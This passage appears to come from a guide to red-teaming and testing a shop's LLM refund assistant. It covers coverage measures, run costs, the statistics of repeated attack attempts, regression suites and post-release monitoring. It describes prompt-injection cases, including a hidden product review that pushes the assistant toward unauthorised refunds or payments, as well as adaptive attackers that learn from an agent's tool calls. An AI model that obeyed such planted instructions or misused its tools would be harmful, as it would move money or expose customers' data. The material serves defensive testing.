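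Nobody has a complete list of attack types, so a team can count the types it has tried but not the share it has covered. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) takes safety rules derived from existing agent benchmarks and measures how many newly generated unsafe cases they fail to cover. For an email agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the uncovered share was 31.8% with one case generator and 56.4% with another, so the measured gap depends on how thorough the search is. The paper acknowledges that complete coverage is unattainable in practice. The shop is better off listing the attack types it has tried, and the ones it knows it hasn't, than reporting a percentage.

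The table below shows which components are visible at each level. A component is "visible" if the tester can record what enters and leaves it. The endpoint column assumes that the tester has no access to server logs. The in-process column assumes that the filters are in the application's code and that the application runs without stubs.

| Component | System prompt alone | Live endpoint | In-process |
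|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | – | Executed | – |
| Input filter | – | Executed | Executed, visible |
| Session store | – | Executed | Executed, visible |
| Retrieval | – | Executed | Executed, visible |
| Prompt assembly | – | Executed | Executed, visible |
| Model call | Executed, visible | Executed | Executed, visible |
| Tool loop and permission checks | – | Executed | Executed, visible |
| Output filter | – | Executed | Executed, visible |
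| Display in the browser | – | Executed, visible (browser test only) | – |

A test can execute a component and still miss most of its code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents. It looked separately at the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the part that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and 41% of its branches, which are the possible outcomes of each decision. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable fake models and servers that make unusual situations easy to set up.

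Tests can also run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. When the researchers inserted small faults into this code, the tests detected only 34% of them. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting them.

The researchers also sampled 700 decision points and found that the tests never reached about half of them. Policy checks were covered best, with every outcome tested in 15 of 30 cases, compared with 9 of 51 for error recovery. The shop's tests could easily have the same gap. They may cover refunds that pass and fail the delivery-date check, but not a refund request that arrives while the order service is down and there is no delivery date to check.

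These were ordinary software tests, so the figures don't measure how much code a red-team run would reach, but they do suggest looking for bugs in the code the tests missed. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that targets this uncovered code, and it found 122 bugs. Developers had confirmed 69 of them when the paper was submitted.

### Tool and permission paths

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) measures coverage on a map of the application instead of its code. The map shows the agents, the tools each may use, the tools each must not use, and the other agents each can hand a task to. Each item is an obligation, and coverage is the share of obligations that at least one test has exercised.

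Measuring coverage takes more care for a forbidden tool than for an allowed one. If an agent never calls the forbidden tool, the test may not have created a situation in which it would. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a restriction as exercised only if the run contains explicit evidence, such as a blocked call or a recorded refusal.

They mapped ten small workflows built with OpenAI's agent software and found 403 obligations. A language model then wrote customer messages intended to trigger each tool call or handover, with up to five attempts at each. The results were:

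| Obligation | Observed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses an allowed tool | 45 of 65 | 69.2% |
| Agent hands over to another agent | 31 of 41 | 75.6% |
| Agent attempts to use a forbidden tool | 23 of 248 | 9.3% |

The paper's abstract gives higher totals for the first two rows, but the paper's results for individual workflows add up to the numbers here. Higher figures are better except in the last row, where each success is a weakness to fix. The other 225 restrictions aren't proven safe, because the model had only five attempts at each and the researchers ran the experiment once.

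Many of the missed tools were objects that the test setup couldn't call as ordinary tools, and a few were two handovers away from the agent that receives the customer's message. A red team that only talks to that agent may have the same trouble reaching tools that require handovers.

The refund assistant is a single agent, so the shop's map is mostly about conditions. The refund tool has separate paths for orders within 30 days, older orders, orders that belong to another customer and orders the shop has already refunded. If every probe uses the 60-day-old kettle, the tool counts as covered even though the tests have tried only one of its four paths.

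Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that branch coverage suits agents poorly, because an agent may run the same harness code to read a file and to overwrite it. They therefore treat each new sequence of tool calls as new behaviour. Branch coverage is still good at finding faults in the harness, while tool sequences are better at showing what the model can be led to do.

Nobody knows how many sequences are possible, so a percentage needs an estimated total. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen:

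estimated total = paths seen + (paths seen exactly once)² ÷ (2 × paths seen exactly twice)

Suppose the shop's traces contain 12 different paths, of which 6 appear once and 3 appear twice. The estimated total is 12 + 36 ÷ 6 = 18, so coverage is 67%. If the next run finds a thirteenth path, the estimate rises to about 21 and coverage falls to 61%, even though the testers have seen more paths. A fall like this is a sign that the application has more paths to find.

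Bhardwaj also measures how many tools the tests used, how many distinct states they reached, how many tools they called with extreme values, and how many of the intended models they tried. At the shop, extreme values would include an order delivered exactly 30 days ago and one delivered 31 days ago. He combines all five measures into one score, which is zero if any measure is zero. The separate figures are more useful, since a developer can't tell from the combined score what to test next.

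### What a run costs

The model fees for a run follow from a simple formula:

cost = objectives × repeats × (turns × (target cost + attacker cost) + judge cost)

An objective is one thing the attacker wants, such as a refund on the 60-day-old kettle. The target cost is the price of the model calls the application makes to answer one message, and the attacker cost is the price of generating one message with the attack generator. The judge runs once on each finished conversation.

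Suppose the shop has 200 objectives and tries each five times, for 1,000 attempts. In a prompt-only test with fixed attacks, each attempt has one turn and no attacker cost. The target costs $0.004 per attempt and the judge costs $0.002, so the run costs 1,000 × $0.006 = $6.

In an in-process test, the attacker adapts over five turns. Each turn costs $0.005 for the attacker and $0.04 for the target, because one message can lead to several model calls. The judge adds $0.01 per five-turn attack, so the run costs 1,000 × (5 × $0.045 + $0.01) = $235.

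Running the same conversations against the endpoint incurs the same model fees, but the endpoint's rate limit can limit how fast the test runs. If it accepts 20 requests a minute, the 5,000 turns take at least 4 hours 10 minutes.

All these prices are invented, and real ones vary widely. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials for $227, or about 3 cents each. He estimates that 5,000 runs of a complex agent on a frontier model would cost $5 to $15 each, or $25,000 to $75,000 in total. The shop should therefore measure the cost of 20 attempts before it budgets for 1,000. Later turns usually cost more than early ones because the model processes the whole conversation again. Trying three attack strategies for each objective triples the bill, while stopping at the first success lowers it.

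Coverage goals can also make testing slower and more expensive, since the number of agent-and-tool pairs grows quickly in a large application. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's experiment took nearly 11 hours and 3,637 calls to the model that wrote the messages. One workflow with 132 forbidden pairs took almost half that time.

The formula leaves out staff time and resets, which may cost more than the model fees. If a developer who costs $100 an hour spends three eight-hour days connecting the in-process test, that $2,400 of work equals the model fees for about ten full runs. If restoring the staging data takes 30 seconds and the attempts run one after another, 1,000 resets add 500 minutes to an endpoint test, twice the delay from the rate limit. Someone also has to read the flagged conversations. At three minutes each, 50 of them take two and a half hours.

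Saved traces can reduce the cost of testing. If the shop corrects its oracle or adds a coverage measure, it can apply the change to old traces without running the assistant again. Bhardwaj counts this as a 100% saving, but that figure leaves out the cost of the original runs. Old traces also can't show how the assistant behaves after a change to its prompt.

### How many repeats are enough

If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is:

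1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 2% of the time has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 63.6% chance in 50. Five attempts are enough to find attacks that work often, but they will miss most of the rare ones.

When an attack never succeeds in testing, the same formula gives an upper limit on its success rate. After zero successes in 60 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound is 4.9%, because an attack with a higher rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound. Only valid runs count as attempts.

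The shop needs about 300 attempts to get the bound down to 1%. At the in-process prices above, that costs $70.50 for one objective and $14,100 for all 200. It makes sense to try every objective five times and save the 300-attempt runs for attacks that could move money or expose customers' data.

Comparing two versions of the assistant takes more runs than people tend to expect. The number needed for each version is approximately:

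n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real rise. The shop needs about 80 runs of each version to detect a rise in the attack success rate from 5% to 20%, and about 470 runs of each to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

With too few runs, the shop can't yet tell whether a test has passed or failed. Bhardwaj therefore adds a third result, "inconclusive". In his example, an agent must complete its task at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of trials. After 50 or 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval still includes rates below 85%, so the result is inconclusive. After 200 trials, the agent passes.

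A sequential test can save runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping when it crosses a limit set in advance. Bhardwaj considers an agent that should pass 90% of its trials and may have dropped to 80%. By his formulas, a decision takes about 54 trials on average whether or not the drop has happened, roughly half the 109 he gives for a fixed-length test. (The paper prints 34 for an agent that has got worse, which doesn't match its own formula.) Stopping whenever the result looks good, without such a limit, makes false conclusions much more likely.

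Comparing many objectives also produces more false alarms. If the shop tests each of its 200 objectives separately with a 5% false alarm rate, about 10 will appear to have got worse even if nothing has changed. To reduce these false alarms, the shop can use a stricter threshold for each objective or rerun the flagged ones before anyone investigates.

### Related probes and attackers who adapt

The 4.9% bound assumes that the 60 attempts are independent. Suppose they consist of 12 wordings of the hidden review, each tried five times. If the assistant resists a wording once, it will probably resist it again, so the later repeats add less information. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

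effective attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats for each wording, and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same wording. If ρ is 0.5, the 60 attempts are equivalent to 20 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to about 14%. The shop can't estimate ρ from a run with no successes. The cautious choice is to count the 12 wordings as 12 attempts, which gives a bound of 22%.

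Even the 12 wordings may be very similar, especially if one model wrote them all from the same example. Attempts can also be related because they share a customer account, a cached reply or a set of retrieved reviews.

The bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies each failure and tries something new. Zhang and colleagues compared two automated attackers on the AgentDojo benchmark, each with at most 100 runs per user task. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, an attacker that learned from the agent's tool calls achieved 70.7% of its goals, while a simpler one that didn't achieved 37.7%. The simpler attacker also lacked another improvement. When the researchers removed only the tool-call feedback from the stronger attacker, its success rate fell to 59.6%. A low success rate with a fixed set of probes is therefore weak evidence about how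 a patient attacker would do.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 55% chance of failing all 60 attempts in a test, but an attacker who keeps repeating it will almost certainly succeed eventually. The hidden review makes repetition easy because the attacker posts it once and gets a new attempt whenever a customer asks about the kettle.

### When to run each test

A sensible schedule runs the cheap tests often and the slow ones when something that only they can reach has changed. With the invented prices from above, the shop's schedule might be:

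| When | Test | Size | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit to the system prompt | Prompt-only | 200 objectives, 5 repeats | $6 |
| Every merge of new code into the shared version | In-process | 20 objectives, 5 repeats | $23.50 |
| Before a release and after a configuration change | Endpoint | 200 objectives, 5 repeats | $235, plus at least 250 minutes |

The 20 objectives for each merge should include the most damaging attacks and any that involve the changed code. Tests triggered only by merges would miss configuration changes, such as a new filter setting, a different model version or a new source of reviews, because these don't need a code change. Srivastava and colleagues also recommend repeating a red-team exercise whenever the application's structure changes.

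*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a similar schedule for fields such as healthcare. Unit tests of filters and prompt-building code run on every code change. Larger batches run on development and staging copies when the model or configuration changes, and a bad result can block the release. Realistic scenarios run before release, and selected tests continue afterwards. Zhou applied the framework to an assistant in a clinical research platform, but this single case study doesn't measure whether the schedule catches more failures than another would.

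Both schedules depend on a regression suite, a fixed set of tests for failures the team has already found and corrected. Zhou suggests that testers first search freely for attacks that work, then turn the most important ones into tests that anyone can repeat. The suite checks whether the assistant still follows its rules, and the wording of its answers can vary.

For each failure, the shop should save the attack, the starting data, the oracle and the success rate before the fix. The rate determines how many repeats the regression test needs. If an attack used to work 20% of the time, 14 clean attempts are good evidence that the fix helped, because the old version would have passed all 14 less than 5% of the time. If it used to work 2% of the time, the shop needs 149 clean attempts for equally strong evidence, since a single attempt would pass 98% of the time even without a fix.

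One canned refund call is enough to test a fix in ordinary code, such as the delivery-date check, but the hidden review still needs repeated runs.

The shop should report regression results separately from results on new probes. The regression suite consists of old failures that have been fixed, so its attack success rate will normally be near zero. Mixing its results with those from new probes makes the assistant look safer as the suite grows.

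### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to find reliably. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a run of 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of finding it, but the fault would occur about ten times a month in a shop with 100,000 monthly conversations.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* argues that operators should treat such failures as a normal part of running an application, since neither testing nor filters can remove them all. It lists what to log for each of 14 kinds of threat. In one example, similar to the hidden review, a page of product reviews contains a buried instruction to make a payment. The paper recommends logging the identifier and a fingerprint of every retrieved document, so that staff can find documents that keep appearing before violations or that someone has altered. It also recommends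 watching for users who send many slight variations of a refused request, as adaptive attackers do.

This position paper bases its argument on how the attacks work, not on measured detection rates. False alarms could be a serious problem. If a judge reads all 100,000 conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff receive about 1,000 false alarms for the ten real failures. The paper acknowledges that logs also create a risk, because they can contain card numbers and other private data.

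The main objection to monitoring is that it finds harm late. By the time an alert arrives, the refund may have gone out, and the shop can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has read it. Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when the damage is permanent. It works better when the shop can still undo the action, for instance by holding every refund for an hour.

For refunds, the shop can avoid most of the false alarms by running its test oracle on the production records. A query for refunds on orders delivered more than 30 days earlier needs no judge, and the few exceptions that staff have approved are easy to exclude. If the query finds an unapproved refund, the shop can stop the payment, trace the conversation and add the attack to the regression suite.
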